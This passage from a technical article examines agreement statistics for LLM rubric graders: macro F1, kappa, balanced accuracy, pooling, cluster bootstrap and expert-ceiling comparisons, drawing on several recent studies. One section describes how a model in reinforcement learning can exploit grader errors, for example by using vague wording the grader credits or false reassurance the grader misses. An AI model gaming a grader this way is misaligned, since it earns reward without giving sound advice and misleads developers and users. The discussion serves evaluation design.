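F1 for "not met" = 1 − *d* ÷ 2(1 − *m*)

Since 1/*m* + 1/(1 − *m*) = 1/[*m*(1 − *m*)], the average of the two is

macro F1 = 1 − *d* ÷ [4*m*(1 − *m*)]

The expected disagreement for Scott's pi is 2*m*(1 − *m*), so

Scott's pi = 1 − *d* ÷ [2*m*(1 − *m*)]

Macro F1 equals (1 + pi) ÷ 2. For physicians A and B, *d* is 0.10 and *m* is 0.90, so macro F1 is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.36 = 0.72. Their pi is 0.44, and (1 + 0.44) ÷ 2 is also 0.72.

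Both statistics are much older than language models. *On similarity coefficients for 2x2 tables and correction for chance* (Warrens, 2008) lists the average of the two F1 scores as an index that Rogot and Goldberg proposed in 1966. It also proves that correcting this index for chance, using Scott's definition of chance, gives Scott's pi. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) traces the similarity to an assumption that F1 shares with Fleiss' kappa, which equals pi for two raters. Both replace the raters' separate base rates with their average.

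Hisada and colleagues report figures that fit the formula. On the 911 criteria that two physicians labelled in identical wording, kappa is 0.512 and macro F1 is 0.756, which is exactly (1 + 0.512) ÷ 2. The study used Cohen's kappa rather than Scott's pi, but the two are almost equal when the raters' base rates are similar. The formula also gives the reported macro F1 of the study's nine graders to within 0.003.

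Macro F1 looks higher than pi because a grader that guesses at the physician's own base rate has an expected macro F1 of about 0.50 but an expected pi of about 0. A macro F1 of 0.70 therefore corresponds to a pi of 0.40. Yan and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.76 for their grader and 0.89 between physicians, which correspond to pi values of 0.52 and 0.78. The grader's macro F1 is 85% of the physicians' value, but its pi is 67% of theirs.

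By this formula, macro F1 for the earlier tables with ten disagreements in 100 responses falls from 0.90 at a base rate of 50% to 0.84 at 80%, 0.72 at 90% and 0.47 at 95%. When half the labels are "met", macro F1 equals percent agreement. This is why the two figures match for the physicians in Hisada and colleagues' study, whose labels were close to balance. They agreed on 75.6% of criteria and had a macro F1 of 0.756.

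### Sensitivity and specificity

Macro F1 depends on the number of disagreements but not on their direction. Suppose a strict grader has the table (85, 10, 0, 5) with physician A, and a lenient grader has the table (85, 0, 10, 5) on a different set of 100 responses. Both agree with the physician on 90 responses and have a macro F1 of 0.72. But the strict grader catches all five responses that the physician failed, while the lenient grader catches only five of the 15 that the physician failed.

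Two rates separate these errors:

sensitivity = share of the reference's "met" responses that the grader labels "met"

specificity = share of the reference's "not met" responses that the grader labels "not met"

The strict grader has a sensitivity of 85 ÷ 95 = 0.89 and a specificity of 1. The lenient grader has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33. These are the recall figures for "met" and "not met". Two common summaries combine them:

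balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2

Youden's J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the two measures rank graders in the same order. A grader that guesses at random has an expected J of 0 and an expected balanced accuracy of 0.50, however often it guesses "met". Opitz interprets balanced accuracy as the grader's chance of correctly labeling a response chosen by picking "met" or "not met" at random, then picking a random response with that reference label.

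The Matthews correlation coefficient, also known as the phi coefficient, is the correlation between the two sets of labels:

Matthews correlation = (*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

In this formula only, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the four counts in their usual order. According to *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021), a Matthews correlation of 0 means a prediction is no better than random guessing, and a high positive value requires few errors of either kind. The correlation is the same whichever rater is the reference. Its absolute value is the geometric mean of two J values, one with the physician as the reference and one with the grader.

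| Compared with physician A | Physician B | Grader that reads | Always-"met" grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.44 | 0.39 | undefined |

If a grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, kappa and the Matthews correlation change with the base rate, while J and balanced accuracy do not. Opitz shows that reweighting the responses so that half of them meet the criterion turns kappa into J.

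Sensitivity and specificity can also predict how reliable a label will be on a new set of responses. If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, 92% of its "not met" labels are correct when half the responses meet the criterion, but only 68% are correct when 85% do. Precision measured on one data set does not apply to another in which a different share of responses meets the criterion.

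### How grader errors shrink score differences

A benchmark is supposed to show which model is better, so a grader needs to preserve the differences between models. For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Meta, argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that developers should choose graders by balanced accuracy.

Suppose a share *x* of a model's responses truly meets a criterion. The grader labels a response "met" either correctly, which happens for *x* × sensitivity of the responses, or wrongly, which happens for (1 − *x*) × (1 − specificity). Adding these gives

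measured pass rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true pass rate

If two models differ by 10 percentage points, the measured difference is on average only J × 10 points. Consider a lenient grader that rarely fails a good response but passes many bad ones, and an even grader that is equally accurate on both:

| | Lenient grader | Even grader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.85 |
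| Percent agreement at a true pass rate of 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Youden's J | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Measured pass rate when the true rate is 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Measured pass rate when the true rate is 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.78 |
| Measured difference | 0.055 | 0.07 |

The lenient grader has higher percent agreement than the even grader, but it shrinks the 10-point difference to 5.5 points, while the even grader shrinks it to 7. At a true pass rate of 0.85, the even grader's percent agreement is no higher than that of an always-"met" grader, which gives every model a pass rate of 1 and so shows no difference between models.

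A higher J does not mean the scores are closer to the true values. The lenient grader's scores are only slightly off, because its two kinds of error largely cancel out at these pass rates, while the even grader's scores are 9 and 12 points too low. A developer who knows the sensitivity and specificity can reverse the equation to recover the true rate. For the lenient grader, (0.84 − 0.40) ÷ 0.55 = 0.80.

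All of this assumes that the error rates are the same for every model. Collot and colleagues warn that they may not be, for example because some graders favour responses from their own model family. Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 0.80, but the lenient grader's specificity is 0.60 for one and 0.50 for the other. Their measured pass rates are 0.84 and 0.86, a difference that comes entirely from the grader.

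### The evidence for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues want a statistic that does not change with the base rate, treats both labels alike and reflects accuracy on each. They reject macro F1 because it depends on the base rate. They reject kappa and Scott's pi for the same reason, and also because these measure consistency between raters rather than accuracy against a known truth. Macro F1 is a rescaled pi, so the base-rate objection is the same for those two.

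The paper gives two examples from Meta's private data, in which a judge (its term for a grader) looks for an undesirable or unusual behaviour. In the first, 83 of 1,000 responses violate a safety policy. Judge A catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69 false alarms. Accuracy, which is percent agreement with the reference, is 0.85 for A and 0.90 for B. B also has the higher macro F1, 0.71 to 0.68, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75.

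In the second example, the judges check whether responses follow a required format, and 200 of the 1,000 responses belong to the less common class. Judge A identifies 50 of these with 20 false alarms, and judge B identifies 40 with none. B has slightly higher accuracy, while A has slightly higher macro F1 and balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues describe A as the better judge in both examples. That conclusion depends on accepting J as the measure of quality, and they do not test whether either judge ranks models more accurately.

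Their simulation does test this. In each of 100,000 scenarios, three judges with random error rates evaluated five models whose true violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. The simulation then checked how often each statistic selected the judge that ranked the models best:

| Statistic used to choose the judge | Chose the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
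| Macro F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 for violations | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy also had the smallest loss when violations in the reference set were rare, while accuracy's loss more than doubled as violations went from common to very rare. The benefit of more reference labels levelled off at about 1,000 to 2,000. For the results in the table, the main text gives 800 reference labels and 200 responses per model, but the appendix gives 2,000 of each.

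The simulated judges are much worse than most real graders. The simulation drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half did worse than guessing. A developer choosing among several good graders may gain less from balanced accuracy than the table suggests.

J also ignores random variation in the scores, which matters when a benchmark has few responses. The standard error of the difference between two measured pass rates, *y*₁ and *y*₂, with *n* independent responses per model, is

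√{[*y*₁(1 − *y*₁) + *y*₂(1 − *y*₂)] ÷ *n*}

With 1,000 responses per model, the standard error is 0.015 for the lenient grader's difference of 0.055 and 0.019 for the even grader's difference of 0.07. Both differences are about 3.6 standard errors, so the two graders separate the models equally well despite their different J values.

In the format example, judge B has the lower J but would be better at detecting a difference between two models. If the models' true rates were 15% and 25%, with 1,000 responses each, the measured difference would be 2.0 standard errors with judge A and 2.3 with judge B, because B's results have no added noise from false alarms. J is the share of the true difference that remains, on average, in the judge's measurements. A developer who wants to know whether a benchmark can detect that difference also needs the standard error.

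### Which error matters more when labels become rewards

In reinforcement learning, random grader errors mainly weaken the signal. Suppose the lenient grader judges criterion 1 of the warfarin rubric, which gives 10 points for sending the father to an emergency department. A response that sends him there earns 9.5 points on average, and one that doesn't earns 4. The difference is 5.5 points, again J times the true difference of 10.

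But graders tend to make errors on particular kinds of response rather than at random, and a model can learn to produce those responses. If the grader always accepts a vague sentence such as "seek medical care if you are worried" for criterion 1, that sentence earns 10 points, more than the 9.5 that correct advice earns on average.

If the grader wrongly marks the same criterion "not met", the response loses points it deserves. The model may then learn to use wording that the grader recognises, or it may stop giving the advice if the grader almost never credits it. But the model cannot gain points by causing this error. False "met" labels are therefore usually the greater danger in training for criteria with positive points, so specificity deserves the most attention there.

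The reverse is true for negative criteria, where sensitivity deserves the most attention. Criterion 4 deducts 8 points for claiming that feeling fine rules out bleeding in the brain. With a false "not met", the response loses no points, so the model can learn to give false reassurance in a form that the grader misses. A false "met" deducts points from a response that doesn't make the claim.

The more dangerous error is the one that raises the score, which is a false "met" on a criterion with positive points and a false "not met" on one with negative points. A single sensitivity or specificity figure for a whole rubric set mixes the two cases, so a developer should calculate each measure separately for positive and negative criteria. This is unnecessary when rubric writers word every pitfall positively, as Gunjal and colleagues do, because a false "met" then always raises the score.

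The average error in case scores is a partial check on whether graders give too many points. In Hisada and colleagues' study, all nine graders gave lower case scores on average than the physicians' agreed labels did, by between 0.046 and 0.219. But the average does not show whether the graders missed good content or saw faults that were not there, and a model in training could still exploit the errors that raise scores.

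### When the reference is wrong

Sensitivity and specificity treat the reference labels as correct, and swapping the raters changes the result. The grader that reads has a J of 0.42 with physician A as the reference, but J would be 0.36 if the two were swapped. Macro F1, like Scott's pi, is the same whichever rater is the reference, so it suits a comparison of two physicians.

Errors in the reference also make J depend on the base rate. Suppose a grader makes no mistakes, and the reference is a physician who labels 95% of responses correctly. When half the responses truly meet the criterion, the grader's measured sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, and J is 0.90. When 95% meet it, half of the physician's "not met" labels are wrong. The grader disagrees with those labels, so its measured specificity falls to 0.50 and J to about 0.50. On imbalanced criteria, low specificity may therefore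 reflect the physician's mistakes as much as the grader's. Telling them apart requires reviewing the responses that the physician marked "not met" and the grader marked "met".

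## Combining many criteria into one agreement figure

The two-way tables so far cover one criterion at a time. A rubric set can have thousands of criteria, and developers usually want a single figure for the grader. They can pool all the judgments into one two-way table, or calculate agreement for each criterion and average the results. They can also calculate agreement within each case, or ignore the labels and compare final case scores. Depending on the method, the same labels can produce a good or poor agreement figure.

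### Pooling can reward guessing

Pooling is simple and uses every label. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, pools the grades from 101 tasks before calculating kappa and macro F1. Its best grader scores slightly above the agreement between two experts on kappa (0.61 to 0.59) and slightly below it on macro F1 (0.80 to 0.81). The experts' two figures can't come from the same pooled table, because macro F1 is never higher than (1 + kappa) ÷ 2, which is 0.795 for a kappa of 0.59.

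A larger problem is that pooling changes what kappa counts as chance. Suppose two raters label 400 responses on each of two criteria. Responses meet the first criterion 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time. The raters know these base rates but don't read the responses, and each guesses independently at the right rate. On average, their tables are:

| | Two-way table | Percent agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 |
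|---|---|---|---|---|
| First criterion | (361, 19, 19, 1) | 0.905 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Second criterion | (1, 19, 19, 361) | 0.905 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | (362, 38, 38, 362) | 0.905 | 0.81 | 0.905 |

Percent agreement is the same in every row, but in the pooled table half of all labels are "met", so chance agreement is only 0.50 and kappa is (0.905 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.81. The pooled kappa is high because the raters know that the first criterion is easy and the second is hard, even though they cannot tell a good response from a bad one on either criterion.

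The size of this effect depends on how much the base rates differ between criteria. For raters who guess at each criterion's base rate,

pooled kappa = variance of the criteria's base rates ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the pooled base rate and each criterion has the same number of responses. In the example, both base rates are 0.45 away from the average of 0.50, so pooled kappa is 0.45² ÷ 0.25 = 0.81. The ratio is the share of the variance in labels that comes from which criterion is being judged, a share that Borgohain and Mariathas estimate for HealthBench.

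### Results by question and by criterion

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, report agreement at several levels for a grader of chemistry answers. Their data set, RiceChem, contains 1,240 student answers to four university exam questions, which teaching staff had graded on 27 criteria. The grader was Google's Gemini-3-Flash, which judged each criterion separately after seeing five labelled examples. On a test set of 121 answers, it agreed with the human labels as follows:

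| Question | Judgments | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ionization energies | 256 | 73.4% | 0.435 |
| 2. Light absorption | 186 | 73.7% | 0.492 |
| 3. Hybrid orbitals | 203 | 91.6% | 0.831 |
| 4. Law of Multiple Proportions | 174 | 86.2% | 0.489 |
| All | 819 | 80.7% | 0.587 |

Questions 2 and 4 have almost the same kappa, although agreement is 12.5 percentage points higher on question 4. Most students met most of the criteria on question 4, so chance agreement was high.

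The results for single criteria come from a separate run of the same grader, with a pooled kappa of 0.593. One criterion on question 4 is that the student says elements combine to form compounds. The grader matched the human label on 27 of 29 answers (93.1%), but kappa was 0. With so few disagreements, kappa can be exactly 0 only if either the grader or the human labelled all 29 answers "met". As Rao and Callison-Burch point out, a grader could reach this accuracy by always answering "met".

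The lowest kappa, −0.385, was for a criterion that gives one point for partly explaining the link between potential energy and ionization energy. The grader matched the human label on only 5 of 32 answers, because it tended to give credit where the human had not. Another criterion gives two points for a full explanation, and the human graders apparently treated the two criteria as alternatives. A grader that sees one criterion at a time lacks this information and may reasonably give the partial-explanation point to a full explanation as well. If so, rewording the criterion would help more than changing the grader.

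The plain average of the 27 kappas is 0.52, lower than the pooled 0.59. The share of all students who met a criterion ranged from 15% to 93%. A grader that guessed using only these base rates would have a pooled kappa of about 0.22 by the formula above.

A similar spread between criteria appears in a mental health evaluation. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares the majority vote of three models with a human consensus on chatbot responses to users who show signs of psychosis. Overall kappa was 0.74, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

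### Averaging over criteria

Vanbelle (2017), in *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data*, explains that an overall kappa for grouped items assumes that all items in a group have the same chance of each label. In her example, two observers rated images of each patient swallowing a thin and a thick liquid. The ratings differed between the liquids on two of the measures, and Vanbelle advises a separate kappa for each liquid. Ratings usually differ at least as much between rubric criteria, which is a statistical reason to keep the criteria apart.

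A plain average of kappas can understate how well raters agree, because it may leave out items on which they agreed completely. If both raters give every response the same label, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports five items on which eight raters agreed completely and kappa could not be calculated. On another item they agreed 97% of the time and kappa was 0.027. Averaging only the defined kappas would drop those five items but keep the 0.027.

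*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* avoids this by adding before dividing. Applied to criteria, the method is

combined kappa = sum of (percent agreement − chance agreement) ÷ sum of (1 − chance agreement)

with chance agreement calculated separately for each criterion. A criterion with no variation adds 0 to both sums. The two guessing raters get a combined kappa of 0, as they should, and the RiceChem grader gets 0.53. Very imbalanced criteria have little weight in this figure, so the paper also advises readers to check each kappa separately.

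Measuring agreement on each criterion requires many responses graded on that criterion, and many rubric sets don't have enough. ResearcherBench, another benchmark that Rao and Callison-Burch used, has 931 criteria, each written for a single question. They graded three responses per question, far too few to calculate a kappa for each criterion.

With at least two responses per criterion, a developer can still estimate how much of a pooled kappa guessing could explain. The developer takes the expert labels for two different responses to the same question and computes kappa as if the labels came from two raters. If the responses are independent, any agreement beyond chance comes only from some criteria being easier than others. A grader's pooled kappa should be well above the kappa computed this way.

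### How few minority labels make a figure unstable

On an imbalanced criterion, a single response can change kappa a lot. Suppose two raters grade 100 responses. Both mark 93 "met" and 3 "not met", and they disagree on 4, two in each direction, which gives the table (93, 2, 2, 3). Agreement is 96% and kappa is 0.58. If one of the three shared "not met" labels becomes a disagreement, the table becomes (93, 3, 2, 2), and agreement falls only to 95% while kappa falls to 0.42. On a balanced criterion, the same change from (48, 2, 2, 48) to (48, 3, 2, 47) lowers kappa only from 0.92 to 0.90.

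NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, publishes kappa separately for each test item. In its tables, for example, two items with 100 responses each had 96% and 97% agreement but kappas of 0.58 and 0.94.

In RiceChem, one answer can make the same difference. The criterion about compounds and the criterion about the fixed mass of one element each had 27 matches in 29 answers, but kappa was 0 for the first and 0.473 for the second. The second value is only possible if the grader and the human agreed on exactly one "not met". The bootstrap interval, a range found by redrawing the sample many times, ran from 0 to 1 for the fixed-mass criterion and from 0 to 0 for the compounds criterion. If one rater gave all 29 answers the same label on the compounds criterion, that rater's labels are also identical in every redrawn sample, so the interval's apparent precision doesn't indicate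 what more answers would show.

It therefore helps to report how many minority labels the reference contains. If a grader's true specificity is 0.50, an estimate from five failing responses has a standard error of 0.22. With 50 failing responses the standard error falls to 0.07, but if 95% of responses pass, finding 50 that fail takes about 1,000 responses.

### Why intervals should resample whole cases

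A large number of judgments can also make the agreement figure look more precise than it is, because errors can cluster. A grader that misreads a response may get several criteria wrong at once. Errors in the reference can cluster too. On RiceChem's third question, staff gave 13 students full marks by grading the answer as a whole and left every criterion unmarked. The data set therefore records "not met" on all seven criteria for these correct answers, so a perfect grader would appear to make seven mistakes on each.

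A confidence interval computed by resampling single judgments treats those seven mistakes as independent. The cluster bootstrap keeps them together by resampling whole cases. As Vanbelle describes it, one draws as many cases as the original data contains, at random and with replacement, and includes all the judgments from each. One then recalculates kappa and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the kappa values.

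*Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* uses this method for nine yes-or-no findings per patient, with 5,000 resamples. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* justifies it for medical scans on the grounds that the patients are a random sample but the lesions within a patient are not. For rubrics, if several models answer the same question, the developer should draw the question together with all its responses.

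The cost of clustering is approximately

design effect = 1 + (average judgments per case − 1) × correlation within a case

Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments that would carry the same information. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89.3% agreement on 664 criteria from 100 model solutions. If the correlation between errors in the same solution were 0.3, the design effect would be 2.7 and the 664 judgments would be equivalent to about 247 independent ones. The margin of error would grow from 2.4 to 3.9 percentage points.

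Ignoring clusters can also produce false findings. In Vanbelle's simulations, a test for a difference between two kappas gave far too many false positives once the correlation within clusters passed about 0.3. Rao and Callison-Burch found that five labelled examples corrected 54 of the RiceChem grader's judgments but made 32 others wrong. An ordinary test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, but they decline to claim significance because the judgments are nested within answers. A correlation of only 0.1 between judgments on the same answer would raise the p-value to about 0.06.

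The same correction affects comparisons between models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies it to a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. In almost every resample, the benchmark had too few questions to identify the better model in five or six of nine pairs of neighbouring models.

### From labels to case scores

Agreement within a case is the share of its criteria on which the grader and the expert give the same label. Averaging this over cases gives each case equal weight, whereas pooling all the labels gives more weight to cases with long rubrics. If a grader matches 38 of 40 labels on one case and 2 of 4 on another, pooled agreement is 91% and the average per case is 73%. Even the per-case average can hide a minority of badly graded cases, as in the medical benchmark ClinConsensus. Calculating kappa within a case is rarely useful, because each case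 has few labels and because kappa is still raised by knowing which criteria are easy, as it is when labels are pooled.

None of these figures takes points into account. In the warfarin case, the physician's labels give a score of 0.10. The criteria are worth 10, 6, 4 and −8 points, so the effect of a mistake depends on where the grader makes it:

| Criteria the grader gets wrong | Labels that match | Case score | Error |
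|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 of 4 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.60 | +0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 of 4 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.10 | 0 |

The grader in the last row is wrong about three of the four criteria, but its score is right because the 10 points it wrongly awards for emergency care offset the 6 + 4 points it withholds for the other advice. The grader in the fourth row matches more labels but gives a dangerous response full marks.

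When criteria are combined into a case score, a grader's errors partly cancel if some are too lenient and others too strict, but not if they all go in the same direction. Suppose a grader is wrong on 20% of equally weighted positive criteria. If its errors are independent and equally likely to be too lenient or too strict, the typical error in a case score is about 0.14 with 10 criteria and 0.07 with 40. If all its errors are too lenient, its scores are 0.20 too high on average, however long the rubric is.

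One grader is often stricter than another. According to *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), model judges were systematically stricter than human experts on rubric items. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Gemini-3-Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as graders on ResearcherBench. They disagreed on 600 of 2,793 judgments, and in 452 of these Gemini marked the criterion "met" and Claude marked it "not met". Gemini's case scores averaged 0.10 higher than Claude's. The gap was larger for OpenAI's research system (0.15) than for Google's (0.12), even though the graders agreed on slightly more labels for OpenAI's system (77.2% versus 75.4%).

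A developer who uses the scores should therefore measure their error directly. Hisada and colleagues report the average error, but the average absolute error is also useful because it measures how far off a grader is on a typical case. Correlation with expert scores cannot replace these measures, because it stays the same when every score is too high by the same amount. On a set of 100 chatbot conversations with synthetic reference labels, Rao and Callison-Burch found a rank correlation of 0.81 for Gemini-3-Flash, although its scores were 0.17 too high on average.

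The grader that matches the most labels can also differ from the one with the most accurate scores. On 80 of the same conversations, a panel of three models matched 57.1% of the reference labels and Gemini alone matched 60.4%, but the panel's scores were slightly closer to the reference, with a root-mean-square error of 0.200 compared with Gemini's 0.213. Each setup ran only once, so the difference may be noise.

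## How an expert ceiling is built and why a grader can exceed it

A grader's agreement figure depends on whose labels the developer uses as the reference, and the expert ceiling depends on how the developer measures agreement among the experts. In a simple model described below, the same experts match each other on 77% of responses, a majority vote on 84%, and a majority vote that includes their own label on 89%. Scoring the grader in one of these ways and the experts in another can make a mediocre grader appear to pass the ceiling or an excellent one appear to miss it.

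### Where reference labels come from

The cheapest reference is a single expert's label, which reflects all of that expert's mistakes and personal standards. With three or more experts, a developer can use a majority vote, which removes any mistake that only one of three experts made. Adjudication usually starts with two experts. If they agree, their label stands, and if they disagree, another expert or a panel decides.

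Adjudicators who know which label each expert gave may defer to the more senior expert. If they see the grader's label, they may move the reference label towards it. A model that helps people review their labels can also raise its own measured agreement with them, as *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) points out. That study of translated benchmarks reports the agreement between its annotators before they reviewed their labels with help from GPT-5.2.

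Developers can measure agreement among experts in several ways. They can compare experts in pairs. They can compare each expert with a reference built from the others, which is called a leave-one-out comparison. Or they can compare each expert with the final reference, which that expert's own vote helped to decide.

### A model with raters who are right 87% of the time

Suppose that every expert gives the correct label on 87% of responses, whichever label is correct, and that experts make their errors independently. If one rater is right with probability *r* and another with probability *s*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

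agreement = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *s*)

Two experts therefore agree on 0.87² + 0.13² = 77.4% of responses. A majority of three experts is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, so it is right more often than a single expert, on 0.87³ + 3 × 0.87² × 0.13 = 95.4% of responses. A grader as accurate as one expert agrees with this majority on 0.87 × 0.954 + 0.13 × 0.046 = 83.6% of responses.

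An expert on the panel has an advantage because they differ from the majority only when both colleagues take the opposite side. This happens on 0.87 × 0.13² + 0.13 × 0.87² = 11.3% of responses, so the expert agrees with the majority on 88.7%.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two experts with each other | 77.4% |
| Grader as accurate as an expert, with a majority of three | 83.6% |
| Expert with a majority of three that includes the expert's own vote | 88.7% |
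| Perfect grader with one expert | 87.0% |
| Perfect grader with a majority of three | 95.4% |

A developer who compares the grader's 83.6% agreement with the majority to the experts' 77.4% pairwise agreement will conclude that the grader is better than an expert, when the two are equally accurate. Even a grader that is right on only 80% of responses would agree with the majority 77% of the time, matching the pairwise figure while making about 50% more errors than an expert.

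The opposite mistake is to compare the grader with experts whose votes are part of the reference. To reach 88.7% agreement, a grader would have to be right on about 93% of responses, making little more than half as many errors as an expert.

### Agreement between experts is not an upper limit

Researchers have often treated agreement between people as the most that a machine can achieve. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators, the people who label a data set, approximates an upper bound for a classifier. This does not hold in general under the 87% model, where a perfect grader agrees with each expert more often than two experts agree with each other. This is because the perfect grader differs from an expert only when that expert is wrong, while two experts can differ when either of them is wrong.

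A grader can agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other, even if it knows no more than they do. Suppose 70% of physicians would label a response "met" and 30% would label it "not met". Two physicians chosen at random would agree 58% of the time (0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58). A grader that always gives the more common answer would agree with a random physician 70% of the time.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested this idea with two simulated annotators, who labelled cases at random with probabilities that depended on the case. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 of these noisy labels and then compared it with both annotators on 100 new cases. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other was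 0.16. The model had learned which label was more likely for each case and always predicted it.

In further simulations, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators different thresholds, varied how noisy they were, and hid some of the annotators' information from the model. The model still exceeded the annotators' agreement under a wide range of conditions, as long as it had enough of the relevant information. They also cite 20 published systems that did so on real data. Agreement between annotators still helped predict the model's performance. The correlation between the two was 0.48 in the first set of simulations, so low agreement between people is a reason to expect low agreement from a model.

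### Like and unlike comparisons in recent papers

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compares agreement between two annotators with agreement between the model judge and a single annotator. Six annotators worked in three pairs, and each pair decided whether 30 responses violated a given rubric item. Paired annotators agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. If errors were independent, these figures would mean that the annotators were right on about 94% of responses and the judge on about 92%. The difference may be due to chance, because there were only 90 responses.

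*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) instead compares how often a model agrees with a majority vote to how often two people agree with each other. When people chose the more persuasive of two arguments, pairs of them agreed 56.0% of the time, while the model agreed with their majority 72.0% of the time. Under the 87% model's formula, pairwise agreement of 56% implies that each person picks the argument most people prefer about 67% of the time. One person would then agree with a majority at most 67% of the time, however large the panel. Comparing with a majority instead of another person could explain up to 11 of the 16 percentage points between the two figures, and the model would still be ahead.

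Measuring a model judge and human experts against different references can also hide the judge's shortfall. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its model judges' agreement with the combined labels of five experts to the agreement between pairs of experts. For one score, validity, the judge had a kappa of 0.82 and the expert pairs ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, which the paper describes as comparable. But an expert would normally agree more with the combined labels of five colleagues than with one colleague, so a judge that only reaches the bottom of the pairwise range is probably less accurate than a typical expert.

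### When raters make errors on the same responses

Real errors are rarely independent. Some responses are ambiguous, so experts guess, and on others they may all share a mistaken belief. The table below keeps every expert's accuracy at 87% and changes only how the errors are distributed. In the middle column, experts are always right on 74% of responses and each guess on the remaining 26%, with a 50% chance of being right. In the last column, all experts are wrong on the same 13%.

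| Comparison | Independent errors | Guesses on ambiguous responses | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 77.4% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Outside expert with a majority of three | 83.6% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Expert with a majority that includes the expert's own vote | 88.7% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Perfect grader with one expert | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Perfect grader with a majority of three | 95.4% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

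If experts disagree only because they guess at random on ambiguous responses, a majority vote of three is no more accurate than one expert, because three random guesses are no better than one. Pairwise agreement is then a true upper limit, since nobody can predict a random guess. It is still a mistake to include an expert's own vote in the majority used to score that expert, because doing so inflates their agreement.

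When experts make identical errors, a perfect grader scores below the ceiling. A grader that makes the same errors as the experts would score 100%, although it is wrong on 13% of responses. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy. The bound holds in the first column, where a grader that is right 87% of the time scores 83.6% against the majority, but it fails when the grader shares the experts' errors.

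*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides evidence on how errors are distributed. The three researchers and 13 language models labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, all following the same instructions. The researchers then held out one person at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. If errors were independent, a model's agreement with the held-out person should be about the same in both groups. In the seven tasks with the most reliable human labels, average agreement was 0.89 when the other two agreed and 0.66 when they disagreed. In the other seven tasks, it was 0.81 and 0.65.

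These results lie between the first two columns of the table. Independent errors would give 0.77 in both groups, and pure guessing on ambiguous texts would give about 0.93 and 0.50. People and models find many of the same texts difficult, but models still agree with the held-out person on difficult texts more often than coin flips would.

Nakamura and colleagues also found that models were most likely to exceed the level of agreement between people on tasks where people agreed least. On the seven less reliable tasks, Krippendorff's alpha between people averaged 0.28, while 12 of the 13 models had an alpha with people of between 0.29 and 0.44. On the more reliable tasks, alpha between people was 0.61, and the same models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64.

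A low ceiling can also result from vague instructions. When the researchers rewrote the definitions for one task and added rules for mixed cases, agreement among the same three people on the same texts rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with them reached between 0.54 and 0.64. The three had not trained together or discussed difficult cases, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. In criterion-level grading, a grader that exceeds a low ceiling may therefore have exceeded only the agreement that physicians can reach on badly worded criteria.

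### JHealthBench-L: two physicians and an adjudicated label

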